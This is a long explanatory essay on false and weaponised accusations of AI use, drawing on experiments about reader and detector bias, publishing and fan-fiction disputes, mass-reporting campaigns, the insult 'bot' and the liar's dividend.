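Stack Exchange never tested its moderators for bias on answers known to be human-written. Three experiments used only human writing, so every suspicion of AI use was mistaken. They found fairly small differences in suspicion between groups of writers, and some of these may be due to chance. But suspected writers got much worse ratings, whichever group they belonged to.

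Outside experiments, it's often impossible to tell who was wrongly suspected. Two novelists lost major publishing deals in 2026 after questions about AI, and how their books were written is still disputed. The clearest false accusations in the cases below are against an illustrator who publishes recordings of his drawing process.

### Same text, different names

Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, asked Americans to assess fictional freelancers. Each participant saw four profiles, each with a name, a photo and a press release of 300 to 400 words that the freelancer had supposedly written. Participants read that the freelancers might have used generative AI, and rated each text on a five-point scale from definitely human-written to definitely AI-generated.

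People had written all the press releases. The researchers then edited half of them by hand to sound more like AI, making a few sentences wordier and replacing common words with rarer ones. In one, "friendly villagers" became "affable villagers".

Each experiment compared two groups, and every participant saw both groups in both writing styles. The table combines the answers "probably" and "definitely" AI-generated.

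| Comparison | Participants | Share of texts judged AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| White men and white women | 334 | Men 42.2%, women 35.3% |
| White men and Black men | 334 | White 40.2%, Black 37.2% |
| White men and East Asian men | 272 | White 35.1%, East Asian 42.0% |

Participants suspected men significantly more often than women when the text was in the AI-like style, but suspected both about equally when it was in the plain style. The difference between white and Black men was small enough to be due to chance.

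The result for East Asian men is harder to interpret. The difference was significant in a simple comparison, but not in a fuller model that also included writing style. Both groups' profiles used both styles equally often, so style can't have caused the gap, and the finding is probably fragile. If it's real, participants may have thought of East Asians as keen users of technology, or assumed they needed help with their English. Kadoma and colleagues couldn't tell which.

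In all three experiments, participants judged about 39% of the texts to be AI-generated, but whom they suspected varied. They suspected the two white men, always named Brett Larsen and Graham Meyer, 42% of the time when the other two freelancers were women and 35% of the time when the others were East Asian men. The difference may be due to chance, because each experiment had different participants. Or readers may expect a certain amount of AI text and attribute it to whoever seems most likely to use AI. If so, a writer's risk of being suspected depends partly on who else is being judged.

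The 39% is a false positive rate, though not one to apply to ordinary reading, because the instructions had put AI in everyone's mind.

### When the writing itself looks artificial

Changing the name on a text measures prejudice about the author. Real authors also write differently, and some may naturally write in a way that other people associate with AI. Diagnostic guides for autism, for instance, describe autistic people's language as "formal", "rigid" and "repetitive", which is close to what many readers say about chatbots. (The research behind such descriptions is mostly about children's speech.)

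Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested whether AI-detection software makes more mistakes about autistic writers. They ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. Some posts came from 13 forums about autism, and the rest came from 12 general forums with similar kinds of personal stories. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums as AI-generated and 1.5% of the others. After accounting for length and other features of the text, the odds of a flag were about 25% higher for posts from the autism forums.

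Posts from the autism forums were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often. Chambers and Kelley therefore repeated the test on about 33,000 longer posts, which they cut to 300 words. The detector flagged 1.7% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.2% of the others, and the odds of being flagged were about 50% higher for the autism forum posts.

That is only four or five extra flags per thousand posts. The detector is obsolete, since OpenAI built it to recognise a model from before ChatGPT. The researchers had to infer who was autistic from the forum, so each group probably included some people who belonged in the other, which would hide part of any real difference.

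The cause of the gap is unclear. Detectors tend to flag text when each next word is easy to predict, and this one did too. But the posts from the autism forums were, if anything, slightly less predictable than the others.

None of this measures how human readers judge autistic writing. Chambers and Kelley have only individual stories about that, such as a professor accused of writing emails with AI and a student who thought her "formulaic" style had made her look guilty. These stories can't show how often this happens, but they are plausible, because the non-experts in Russell and colleagues' test also treated neutral, formal prose as a sign of AI.

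#### Non-native English writers

The best-known evidence on non-native writers is also about detection software. Chambers and Kelley cite research by Liang and colleagues, who found that several popular detectors were more likely to flag texts by non-native English speakers. Turnitin, which sells such software to schools, responded that it found a significant difference only in texts of under 300 words. Even if that's right, it doesn't much help people on forums, where many posts and comments are shorter. These findings date from the early years of ChatGPT.

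Kadoma and colleagues studied human judgement, but they changed only the names and photos, so their experiment doesn't show how readers react to English that a non-native speaker actually wrote. Some of their participants took grammar mistakes as a sign of AI and others took them as a sign of a human author, so the same mistake could make one reader more suspicious and another less so.

#### Accusations at school

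Chambers and Kelley mention a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino teenagers reported this.

Race made no clear difference in the freelancer experiment, perhaps because strangers judging a press release know almost nothing about its author. Teachers know their students and may have formed expectations about them. Many teachers also use detectors, so the survey mixes human and software errors. It also relies on self-reports, and some of the teenagers who reported a false accusation may have used AI. Still, the survey is a reason not to conclude from one experiment that race never matters.

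### Lower ratings and fewer jobs

Kadoma and colleagues also asked participants to rate how likely they would be to hire each freelancer, from 0 to 100. Participants who saw no sign of AI gave scores of roughly 70 to 80, while the most suspicious gave about 40. The most suspicious participants also rated the quality of the writing, the ideas and the sentence structure lower. The drop was about the same for every group.

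Some of this drop may occur because people who already dislike a press release conclude that AI wrote it. The researchers controlled for the style of the text but couldn't control who became suspicious. Still, suspicion probably does lower ratings, since learning that AI had written a story lowered them in the study Mehrotra describes.

For an individual freelancer, strong suspicion is associated with a drop of about 35 points compared with no suspicion, but the average effect on a group is much smaller. Participants suspected men about 7 percentage points more often than women, so the extra suspicion would lower men's average by at most about 0.07 × 35, or 2.5 points. Kadoma and colleagues found no significant difference in hiring between groups, but they compared freelancers at the same level of suspicion, which excludes this indirect effect.

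A 35-point gap could easily decide who gets the job when a client is choosing between a freelancer rated 75 and one rated 40. The experiment involved no actual hiring, however, and a real client could ask the freelancer about the text or judge them by earlier work.

### Cases that reach the news

Most detailed accounts of how accusations harm people come from publishing. These cases show what can happen to the accused, but not how often accusations are false. Suppose ten authors lose a book deal in one year and later turn out to be innocent. Half of the accusations would be wrong if people had accused 20 authors that year, but only 0.5% if they had accused 2,000.

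Cases also tend to make the news because they are unusual, such as when they involve a lot of money or a well-known accuser. In May 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, posted that the Caribbean winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize looked entirely AI-generated. Global Voices (2026) describes how quickly the theory spread, and found after a few calls that it might have some basis. An illustrator who loses a small commission over a similar suspicion probably won't make the news, and neither will a writer who quietly admits using AI.

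### Mia Ballard and *Shy Girl*

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. According to The Washington Times (2026), it got good reviews at first and thousands of ratings on the book site Goodreads. McIlroy (2026), in *I Had the Literary Scoop of the Year*, dates the first accusations of AI use to five or six months before the publisher Hachette announced its American edition in July 2025. Hachette released the book in Britain that November.

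In January 2026 a YouTuber posted a video about the book that ran two hours and forty minutes, citing repetitive phrases and strange similes as evidence of AI. It had more than a million views by mid-March. McIlroy, a publishing consultant, heard about the dispute from an employee of the detection company Pangram. He sent Pangram the British edition, and its software classified 78.4% of the text as AI-generated. Two other detection services supported the result, and McIlroy took the story to the *New York Times*.

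A day after the newspaper presented its evidence, Hachette cancelled the American edition and said it had carried out a thorough review, The Washington Times reports. Hachette also pulped the British copies, according to Fortune (2026). Readers had already been complaining for months. McIlroy finds it hard to believe that nobody at Hachette knew, since publishers usually buy self-published books because people are discussing them online.

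Ballard denied using AI. Publishers Weekly (2026) reports that she said a friend who edited the book had used it without her knowledge, while Fortune describes the editor as someone she had hired. She said she was taking legal action, and she deleted her social media posts. In an email to the *New York Times*, which McIlroy quotes, she wrote that the controversy had badly damaged her mental health and that her name was "ruined for something I didn't even personally do".

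If her account is true, the readers were right that the book contained AI-generated text but wrong about who was responsible. A detector can't identify who used AI. Pangram's 78.4% estimates how much of the text is AI-generated, not the chance that Ballard used AI.

The high score doesn't rule out Ballard's explanation either. If an editor used AI to rewrite most of the sentences, a detector might give a high score to a book she had originally written, though this doesn't show that she is telling the truth. Wall (2026) notes in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* that there is no final consensus on how the book was written.

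*Shy Girl* therefore shouldn't count as a proven false accusation, but it shows how little an author can do once a publisher decides to withdraw. McIlroy, who had confidence in the detectors, still thinks their reports should only start a conversation with the author. He thinks Hachette cancelled the book without giving Ballard a chance to defend herself, and that it could instead have published the book with a clear notice and let readers judge.

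### Jerry Falade's book deal

Jerry Falade, a doctoral student at Southern Methodist University, sold his first novel in July 2026. Minotaur Books beat 13 other publishers in an auction for *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*. Reported prices for this book and a second one range from $2 million to $4 million, according to Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026).

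The deal collapsed within days, and this time the suspicion came from inside the industry rather than from readers online. KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026) reports that an editor raised concerns while Falade's agents were still offering the book to publishers. The agents questioned Falade again, said his answers had changed, and withdrew the manuscript. They told publishers they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved from origin to completion", but didn't say that AI had written it.

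Falade disputes much of this. According to Plagiarism Today, he says the agents never asked him about AI and that he didn't agree to anyone running the book through a detector. The agents say they did ask before offering the book, and his agent Marc Gerald denied the claim about detection software. Falade has admitted using AI for research but not for writing. That could explain some of the confusion, because someone who used a chatbot only to look things up might honestly say at first that they hadn't used AI for the book. Or he may have changed his story because the first version was false.

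Falade offered time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book as evidence, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026). He also said he faced extra scrutiny partly because he is Black. We can't tell from the freelancer experiment whether he's right, because an average over hundreds of strangers reading press releases is very weak evidence about the motives of a few people in one negotiation.

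Plagiarism Today argues that the agents must have had serious doubts, because they gave up a commission of at least $300,000. That seems right, but they could have had serious doubts without good evidence. Agents sell many books to the same few publishers, so being wrong about this one could have cost them more than the commission.

Publishers have a similar reason to drop a book on weak evidence. In the United States, copyright protects AI-generated material only if a human contributed enough of the expression, and prompting alone doesn't count. A publisher could therefore pay millions for a book that other people are free to copy.

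As an invented example, suppose a publisher expects to earn $1 million from a book if it's human-written and to lose $3 million if it turns out to be AI-generated. It should cancel when the probability of AI is above 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Counting a further $2 million of harm to an innocent author brings the loss from a wrongful cancellation to $3 million and raises the threshold to 3/(3 + 3), or 50%. Whatever the real figures, when the probability falls between the two thresholds, the publisher gains by cancelling, but it would keep the book if it also had to bear the author's losses.

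Falade hired a lawyer and said he would keep trying to publish the novel. Plagiarism Today says it's possible, even likely, that he wrote the whole book himself, but that there is no way to know.

#### Other authors with drafts and denials

In a similar case in November 2026, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's agent dropped her first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, over suspected AI use, though Mertens had already sold it in several countries. In a letter that Schmidt reposted, the agent acknowledged that Mertens had shown her eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans, but said significant doubt remained about the novel. Pangram's detector had flagged the manuscript, though two others reportedly hadn't. Mertens denies using AI, and told The Bookseller (*Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*) that her drafts, handwritten notes and research show that she wrote it.

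The agent may have had other reasons for dropping her, and drafts can't rule out every kind of AI help. But if eleven drafts and a notebook weren't enough to change the agent's mind, it's hard to say what records an innocent author in her position should have kept.

Some accused authors keep their publishers. KERA mentions that the publisher of *Daggermouth*, a popular romance novel, rejected the accusations against the book. In October, the French publisher Grasset sent the media a letter in which its bestselling author Thélyson Orélien denied using AI. The News International's *Author of bestselling novel denies allegations he used AI for writing* (2026) reports that Orélien admitted to plagiarism in the past. That may make people less willing to believe him, but past plagiarism isn't evidence that he used AI for this novel.

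### David Revoy's recordings

The illustrator David Revoy has published his art online for more than 20 years. He draws every piece by hand and shares sped-up recordings of his pictures taking shape. In *When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI* (Revoy, 2026), he collected dozens of comments from Reddit, YouTube, Instagram and Facebook by people who accused him of using AI or weren't sure whether he had. He says the comments keep coming and are getting stronger.

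Revoy is a better example of false accusation than either novelist, because he has public recordings and a long history of similar work. He selected the comments himself, so they don't show what share of his viewers suspect him, but even a very small share could still produce dozens of accusations. If 500,000 people see a picture and one in 10,000 of them posts an accusation, he will get 50, even though nearly everyone else accepts the picture as his.

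The recordings can't prevent this, because many people will see a picture in a feed or a repost without the timelapse. Someone who has watched the recording may drop the accusation, but Revoy would have to keep proving the same thing to new people for as long as his pictures circulate.

He believes that companies trained image generators on his work without his consent. If that has made the generators' output look more like his pictures, his own style now makes his work look AI-generated. An accuser may correctly notice the resemblance but be wrong about who imitated whom. The more a generator learns from an artist, the more often that artist could face false accusations.

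Revoy describes his frustration but doesn't report losing contracts or income. He turned the experience into "Authenticity Problem", an episode of his weekly comic. Other artists may react differently, particularly those with fewer followers to defend them or with clients who might believe the comments.

### Writing and drawing defensively

People who never face an accusation may still change how they work to avoid one. Kadoma and colleagues predict, but did not test, that students will alter their style to look less like AI and that creators will look for new ways to show that their work is their own.

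Individual cases show some of this. Plagiarism Today added a notice about AI to its site even though its articles are written without AI, and it advises authors to write in software that saves a document's history, keep all their notes and back everything up. Some artists in Chinese commission circles have drawn live in front of their accusers. The author of the Fortune article, a memoirist who wrote it with help from AI, says that a machine taught them what an em dash was "and how to stop using it". Ballard's deleted posts are an example of withdrawal, but she was already at the centre of a scandal. These cases don't show how common defensive habits are among people who haven't been accused.

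Keeping drafts is easy for someone who already types everything into one document, but harder for someone who writes by hand. Detailed records can also feel like surveillance, and Kadoma and colleagues warn that writers may therefore reject tools that log every AI suggestion. They add that such a log might not help, because readers could still think less of the work once they see that AI played any part in it.

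This makes it hard to decide whether to disclose minor uses of AI. Plagiarism Today recommends disclosing all of them, so that an author has an answer ready if questions come up. McIlroy expects publishers to punish honesty, and thinks that admitting to a single AI-written sentence could now lose an author the contract. Both could be right, because disclosure protects an author from seeming to have hidden something, but only if the publisher accepts the disclosed use. If publishers reject books for trivial uses, authors will hide them, and any that are discovered later will look like proof of a bigger lie.

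Writers who change their style to avoid accusations can also make other writers look more suspicious. Suppose that 60% of chatbot texts and 40% of human texts contain a dash. Finding a dash then multiplies the odds that a text is AI-generated by 60/40, or 1.5. If half of the human writers who use dashes give them up, only 20% of human texts will contain one, and a dash will multiply the odds by 3. The writers who gave up dashes are safer, but those who still use them look twice as suspicious as before.

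Recordings could have a similar effect. While few illustrators film themselves working, the lack of a recording is little evidence of AI use. If most start filming, a client may wonder why a painter has no recording, even if the painter never thought to set up a camera.

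## How are reports and accusations used as weapons?

Most of the people who accused David Revoy probably believed that his pictures were AI-generated. Other accusers don't care whether they're right, or know that they're wrong, because they want to silence, embarrass or annoy somebody. People have organised campaigns of false reports for years, mostly in political disputes unrelated to AI. Calling someone a "bot" on Twitter once mainly meant that their account was automated, but by 2017 it had become a common insult. Spammers already post false accusations of AI use automatically, and politicians have called genuine recordings AI-generated. But it's rarely possible to show that a particular accuser meant harm.

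### What a flag leaves out

In 2011, Facebook users flagged a still of two men kissing in the British soap opera *EastEnders* as graphic sexual content. Facebook removed it, then put it back and apologised after critics pointed out that pictures of straight kisses stayed up.

*What is a flag for?* (Crawford and Gillespie, 2014) uses this case to introduce the problem with flags. Facebook could tell that several people had objected, but not whether they found the kiss explicit, disliked gay couples or were joining in with friends. The video app Vine offered a single report button, with no way to give a reason or withdraw the report. Longer menus help a little, but users can only choose from the platform's own categories. They can't say, for example, that a video is disturbing but should stay up.

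Crawford and Gillespie argue that this vagueness is useful to platforms. A company can justify removing something by saying that the community objected, or keeping it by saying that flags are easy to abuse. YouTube kept a heavily flagged video of Neda, a woman shot during the 2009 protests in Iran, because it was newsworthy. If staff notice a campaign against someone, they can use the same freedom to protect the target.

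Vague flags are also useful to people who want to misuse them. Crawford and Gillespie write that a flag may be a prank between friends, part of a fight between professional competitors, revenge for something that happened elsewhere, or bullying, and that "it is often impossible to tell the difference".

False reports are probably a worse problem for AI use than for most other offences. A moderator can dismiss a false report of nudity by looking at the picture, but a false report of undisclosed AI use is much harder to dismiss, because a human-made picture may look AI-generated and the moderator can't see how the artist made it.

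### Organised campaigns

One of the best-known flagging campaigns, "Operation Smackdown", started in 2007 and was still active in 2011. According to research that Crawford and Gillespie cite, bloggers who objected to pro-Muslim content on YouTube asked supporters to flag selected videos as promoting terrorism. They posted step-by-step instructions, made playlists of targets, used Twitter to announce a video to flag each day, and celebrated when YouTube removed one. Many participants may have sincerely believed that the videos broke the rules, so coordination alone doesn't prove that the reports were dishonest.

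Tools meant to protect people from abuse can also quickly be used against them. In 2013, Twitter added a button for reporting individual tweets after Caroline Criado-Perez, who had campaigned for a woman to appear on British banknotes, received a flood of rape threats. Within weeks, white supremacists were using the button to shut down feminists' accounts.

Meta published its first findings on mass reporting and brigading at the end of 2021. In *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*, Gleicher describes a network in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other public critics of the government. Its members filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against their targets. They mostly used authentic accounts and duplicates of them, so checking that a real person filed each report wouldn't have stopped the campaign.

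Meta also removed a network in Italy and France for brigading, which means overwhelming a target with comments, ratings or replies. The network belonged to an anti-vaccination movement called V_V, and its members posted masses of comments on the pages of doctors, journalists and politicians to intimidate them. Meta didn't ban all V_V content. Brigading puts public pressure directly on the target, while mass reporting tries to get the platform to act against the target, who may never learn who complained.

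JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks*, from February 2023, describes a network in Bolivia linked to the government and the ruling party. The network used fake accounts to influence domestic politics and mass-reported opposition figures to get them removed or suppressed.

Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, covers five kinds of threat, but not mass reporting or brigading. That doesn't show that such campaigns have stopped, since Meta chooses what to publish. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that somebody had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably for later use. It discusses them under fraud, but anyone who controlled them could also use them to file reports.

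All of these network cases come from Meta's own investigations, and outsiders can't see the reports. None was about AI use, so the cases show what organised groups can do with a reporting tool but don't show how often anyone does this to suspected AI users.

### Evidence that most flags are honest

Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues (2015), in *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about flags on Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer site. They studied 10 million abuse reports from 2012 and 2013 and the activity of 1.5 million users. The reporting system should have been easy to abuse, because users could file unlimited reports in a few clicks each, with no penalty for false ones.

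Human inspectors checked reports before deleting anything, so Kayes and colleagues could compare all flags with the valid ones, meaning those that the inspectors upheld. They calculated how strongly the two numbers were correlated:

| | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a user received and valid flags received | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Flags a user filed and valid flags filed | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Kayes and colleagues conclude that users generally weren't abusing the tool and that a flagged post very likely broke the rules. The first claim is plausible, but the correlations don't establish the second. If half the flags each user received were valid, the correlation would be 1, even though half of all flags were wrong. A high correlation shows that people who received many flags usually received many valid ones, but it doesn't show what share of flags were valid.

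Even valid flags did not reliably show who deserved a ban. Among the 1% of users with the most flags, the site suspended only 52% of those who asked questions and 54% of those who answered them. This was partly because people who posted more also collected more flags. When Kayes and colleagues subtracted the number of valid flags expected for each user's level of activity, about 64% of the top 1% by this measure had been suspended. About 40% of all suspended users had never received a flag.

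These results don't contradict the cases from Vietnam and Bolivia, because most flags can be honest while a few people still suffer a great deal from false ones. If 99% of 10 million flags were honest, the other 100,000 would be enough for 1,000 false reports against each of 100 activists.

Yahoo's inspectors could also see most offences, such as spam and insults, in the post itself, so they could judge a flag without knowing anything about the person who sent it. A moderator deciding whether a painting is AI-generated may have little to go on besides the reports, and may trust them too much. Most Yahoo users asking for cooking tips or homework help also had little to gain from removing a stranger's answer. A government's supporters have more reason to remove its critics, and an illustrator might have more reason to remove a competitor who is taking their commissions.

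### How "bot" became an insult

Twitter users were accusing each other of being bots (accounts run by software) long before ChatGPT existed. *You are a Bot!* (Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, 2023), the largest study of such accusations, collected about 22 million English-language replies from April 2007 to December 2022 that contained the word "bot". Two people labelled 2,000 of the replies, which the researchers used to train a language model to recognise accusations. The model found 9,069,182 accusations from about 2.4 million accounts. On a test sample, 94% of the replies it flagged were accusations, and it caught 92% of all the accusations in the sample.

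The accusations changed sharply around 2017:

| | Up to 2016 | From 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of replies with "bot" that accused someone | 17.4% | 46.3% |
| Words used in similar ways to "bot" | software, script, machine, program | troll, idiot, moron |
| Common contexts | Repetitive posts, automatic customer service replies | Elections, the pandemic, Brexit |
| Correlation between number of accusers and bot score | 0.23 | 0.08 |

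Assenmacher and colleagues found the words in the second row by training software on the accusations from each period. The software represents words as similar if they appear in similar contexts. Random variation can affect the results, so they trained it five times per period and kept only the words that came up every time.

In the early years, the accounts that people called bots typically posted things like "follow me i follow you" over and over. By 2021, thirteen of the twenty largest groups of tweets that drew accusations were about politics. Most of the other seven came from arguments in which two users called each other bots.

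The accusations also became more abusive. Their scores from software that rates the toxicity of text rose sharply from 2015 and levelled off around 2017. Ordinary replies on Twitter didn't become noticeably more toxic over the same period, and the accusations were much more toxic than the tweets that drew them.

Assenmacher and colleagues conclude that "bot" became a way to dehumanise people by denying that a real person could hold their opinion. That conclusion fits the evidence, but someone can insult an account and still sincerely believe it's automated. Words such as "paid", "shill" and "russian" also became closely associated with "bot" after 2016. Some accusers probably meant that a human propagandist ran the account, which is a factual claim and may sometimes have been correct.

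#### Who accused whom?

To compare the politics of accusers and accused, the researchers used a narrower set of 309,107 accusations whose wording, such as "you are a bot", made the target clear. In a sample of those made after 2016, they found 2,670 pairs of users who both said they lived in the United States. They estimated each user's politics from the political accounts that user followed.

Most accusers leaned left and most of the accused leaned right. People on the right rarely accused each other, while people on the left did so more often.

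This doesn't show that left-wing users were more dishonest. The sample depends on who used Twitter, who gave a location and who followed enough political accounts for their position to be measured. Right-wing accounts may also have included more real bots. And if people mostly argue with their political opponents, most of their accusations will be against opponents, even if made in good faith. Comparing the accusations with ordinary replies between the two sides would help separate these explanations.

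Other evidence suggests that people use the word "bot" against opponents. Assenmacher and colleagues cite Halperin's study of 525 comments on Israeli politicians' Facebook posts before the 2019 election, which found that commenters used "bot" to belittle human right-wingers. They also cite an experiment in which experienced Twitter users, though not participants in general, were more likely to take accounts they disagreed with for bots.

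#### Did more accusers mean a likelier bot?

If accusers were good at recognising bots, accounts with many accusers should be more likely to be automated. Assenmacher and colleagues tested this on 13,638 accounts that at least two people had directly accused. They looked up each account's score from Botometer, a program that estimates how much an account behaves like a bot.

The correlation between the number of accusers and the score was only 0.23 before 2017 and 0.08 afterwards. This is a rank correlation, which would be 1 if accounts with more accusers always had higher scores. Squaring these figures shows that differences in accuser rank account for about 5% of the variation in score rank before 2017 and less than 1% afterwards.

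Before 2017, accounts with more than three accusers tended to have high scores. Later, even accounts with many accusers could have high or low scores, so by this measure, a large number of accusers provided almost no evidence of automation.

Botometer is an imperfect measure, though. Its developers trained it on earlier collections of bots, so it may miss newer kinds, and it can mistake humans for bots. It also measures automation, so it could correctly give a low score to a paid propagandist whom the accuser had loosely called a bot. If its errors are large, the true link between accusers and automation could be stronger than 0.08.

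The researchers could only score accounts that still existed, sometimes years after the accusation. If Twitter had already deleted many of the real bots, the comparison leaves out the correct accusations against them. The test also excludes accounts with only one accuser, so it can't show whether several accusers are more informative than one.

Assenmacher and colleagues accept that Botometer can't determine which accounts were bots, and use it only to compare its definition of a bot with Twitter users' definition. They advise researchers not to treat accusations as reliable data for training or testing bot detectors.

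"AI-generated" may be changing in meaning, as "bot" did. Dibia found reviewers who seemed to use it to mean "generic" or "shallow", and a moderator told Lloyd and colleagues that political opponents accuse each other of posting AI comments. But nobody seems to have tracked the phrase over time on a similar scale.

### Automated accusations against fan-fiction writers

In April 2023, writers on Archive of Our Own (AO3), a large non-commercial fan fiction site, began to receive comments saying that AI had generated their stories. Robertson reported in The Verge article *Someone keeps accusing fanfiction authors of writing their fic with AI* that the first version of the comment named a writing tool called HoloAI. Some of the stories were apparently older than the tools named in the comments. According to Fanlore's *AI generated*, a bot left such comments on thousands of works.

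The motive was unclear. Many people took the comments for an April Fools' joke because they started around April 1, but they continued for days and became nastier. Some writers suspected an advertisement because a later version told readers to check the story with a particular AI detector and "call out all AI-using cheaters". Robertson thought general trolling was the most plausible explanation, because most AO3 users dislike AI and would be poor customers for AI writing tools. The comments also didn't single out any fandom, which a targeted harassment campaign probably would have done.

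Spammers are still posting false accusations of AI use on AO3. The site's *Spotlight on Policy and Abuse*, last updated in March 2026, lists "AI Use Accusation Spam" among the current types of spam. Some spammers now claim they "saw you remove the AI prompts from your work", which the writer can't easily disprove. Columbia News Service's *Fanfiction Authors Say AI Comments Undermine Vital Reader–Writer Connections* (2025) reports that AI almost certainly wrote many of these accusations and that they often promote AI editors or detectors. Some spammers may therefore have a commercial motive, even if the advertising works badly.

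AO3 says that none of the accusations in its list of spam are true and that the bots are meant to alarm or harass people. It can't be sure of the first claim for every story. The secretary of the non-profit that runs AO3 has said that it's generally impossible to tell for certain whether a work is AI-generated unless the author says so. A bot that accuses thousands of writers at random may well accuse a few who did use AI, but its accusations are still worthless as evidence because it would have posted the same thing under any story.

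A spammer can post another accusation with almost no effort, but the accusation can hurt the writer. Robertson quotes a writer who complained on Reddit that the first response they ever received to a posted work was "that fucking AI comment". Another writer, Rose Ding, told Columbia News Service that she considered deleting her account after receiving a generic comment that she had lost her passion for the story. When she shared the comment on the Chinese platform RedNote, she found that other writers had received the same message.

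### When harassers are partly right

AI accusations were harder to separate from other harassment in a 2026 dispute among fans of the television series *Heated Rivalry*. Fansplaining's *Heated Rivalry is at the Center of Fanfic’s AI Reckoning* describes how several popular authors stopped posting or hid their stories in April because of harassment. Some readers demanded faster updates or attacked the plots, and others accused authors of using AI.

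An author who writes as OpalApparition drew suspicion by posting quickly and using supposed signs of the chatbot Claude, such as the number 47 and the name Marcus. The author denied using AI and stopped posting publicly, and many fans offered support.

On June 29, an anonymous group published a 25-page document with much better evidence. Pasting text straight from Claude into AO3's editor can leave behind a distinctive piece of code. The group found this code in 38 works from several fandoms. It appeared twice in one of OpalApparition's stories, and 122 and 402 times in two stories by other writers.

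The code is far stronger evidence than the name Marcus, but it shows only that text came from Claude, not what the author asked Claude to do. It also misses anyone who uses another chatbot or pastes the text into a different document first.

The document's creators condemned harassment and said they wanted authors to be open about AI use. Some fans feared that publishing a list of names would encourage harassment anyway, and more authors deleted or hid their stories in the following week. An accuser can therefore cause harm without intending to, and even a correct accusation can lead to abuse that is wrong whether or not the author lied.

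The case also shows how an author can use the harassment they receive as a defence. Fansplaining reports that some authors had used the accusations they faced to win sympathy, and fans who had defended them felt betrayed when the code turned up. The cruelty of some accusers doesn't show that an author is innocent.

Well-documented cases of extortion are harder to find. The closest example on AO3's list is spam that threatens to expose writers unless they do what the commenter wants, but AO3 doesn't say these threats concern AI use. Competitors have an obvious reason to accuse each other. Crawford and Gillespie mention rivals who flag each other's content but don't describe a specific case.

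### Calling real evidence fake

People can also use an accusation of AI use to escape blame. A politician caught on tape can say the recording is AI-generated, which in effect accuses whoever published it of spreading a fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron named the benefit of such a lie the "liar's dividend". They argue that once people know convincing fakes exist, they may doubt genuine evidence too, so a guilty person gains by denying it.

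*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as a problem of probability. A denial is more believable when people think fakes are common. Suppose, as an invented example, that innocent politicians always deny a damaging recording and half of the guilty ones do. The chance that a denied recording is fake, as viewers see it, then depends on how many such recordings they believed were fake beforehand:

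- If they thought 5% were fake, it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5), or about 10%.
- If they thought 30% were fake, it is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5), or about 46%.

The guilty politician benefits much more in the second case without doing anything differently. If all guilty politicians issued denials, viewers would learn nothing from a denial, and their estimates should stay at 5% and 30%. So publicity about fakes can help liars even if few fakes exist.

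A false accusation may be useful even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) argues that in international criminal trials, claiming that a video is a deepfake can give a side a procedural advantage without persuading the judges. For instance, the other side may have to spend time and money proving that the video is real.

#### Does the lie work?

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the idea in five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician. The others saw an invented statement that called the story misinformation and either stressed that it's hard to know what's true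 or blamed the politician's opponents.

Both statements countered written reports, raising support for the politician by a modest 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations on average. In the first experiment, about 44% of participants who saw no response said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32 to 34% of those who saw a denial. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable.

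The statements produced a significant gain against video in only one of four tests. The gain was 0.14 standard deviations, in a November 2022 test where the politician blamed opponents. That test came just after the midterm elections, when party loyalty may have been stronger, and more participants had heard of deepfakes by then.

It's less clear why the lie works. In the last experiment, it reduced the share of people who believed the politician had made the remark from 44% to about 35%, but earlier experiments with a vaguer question found no significant effect on belief. Some people may support the politician for fighting back, or may want an excuse to stay loyal.

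Calling the story misinformation won 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising. But it wasn't significantly better than just denying the story. Much of the dividend may therefore come from denial in general rather than from fears about fakes. Falsely calling the story misinformation didn't reduce people's trust in the media compared with saying nothing, though each participant saw only one or two such denials.

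These experiments are only indirect evidence about AI today. Only the statements about video alleged deepfakes, while those about written reports alleged that the stories were false. The last experiments took place in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and convincing fake videos are much easier to make now. If people have become more willing to believe that a video is fake, falsely calling a real video fake may work better now than it did then.

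#### A false denial in Sudan

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) describes a false denial that mostly failed. In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said a leaked recording of him and two other men was AI-generated. He argued that their voices were publicly available and that it was now easy to imitate anyone. Later investigations found the recording was authentic.

Mohamed examined 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's statement. About 91% expressed distrust of it, and only two commenters accepted it. Many said AI couldn't have produced the overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang. Others thought Ardol was a liar.

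Popular comments don't represent everyone who read the statement, and people who believed Ardol may have stayed silent. The commenters' best argument is also weaker now because AI systems have improved since 2023, so a similar denial today might be harder to reject on technical grounds.

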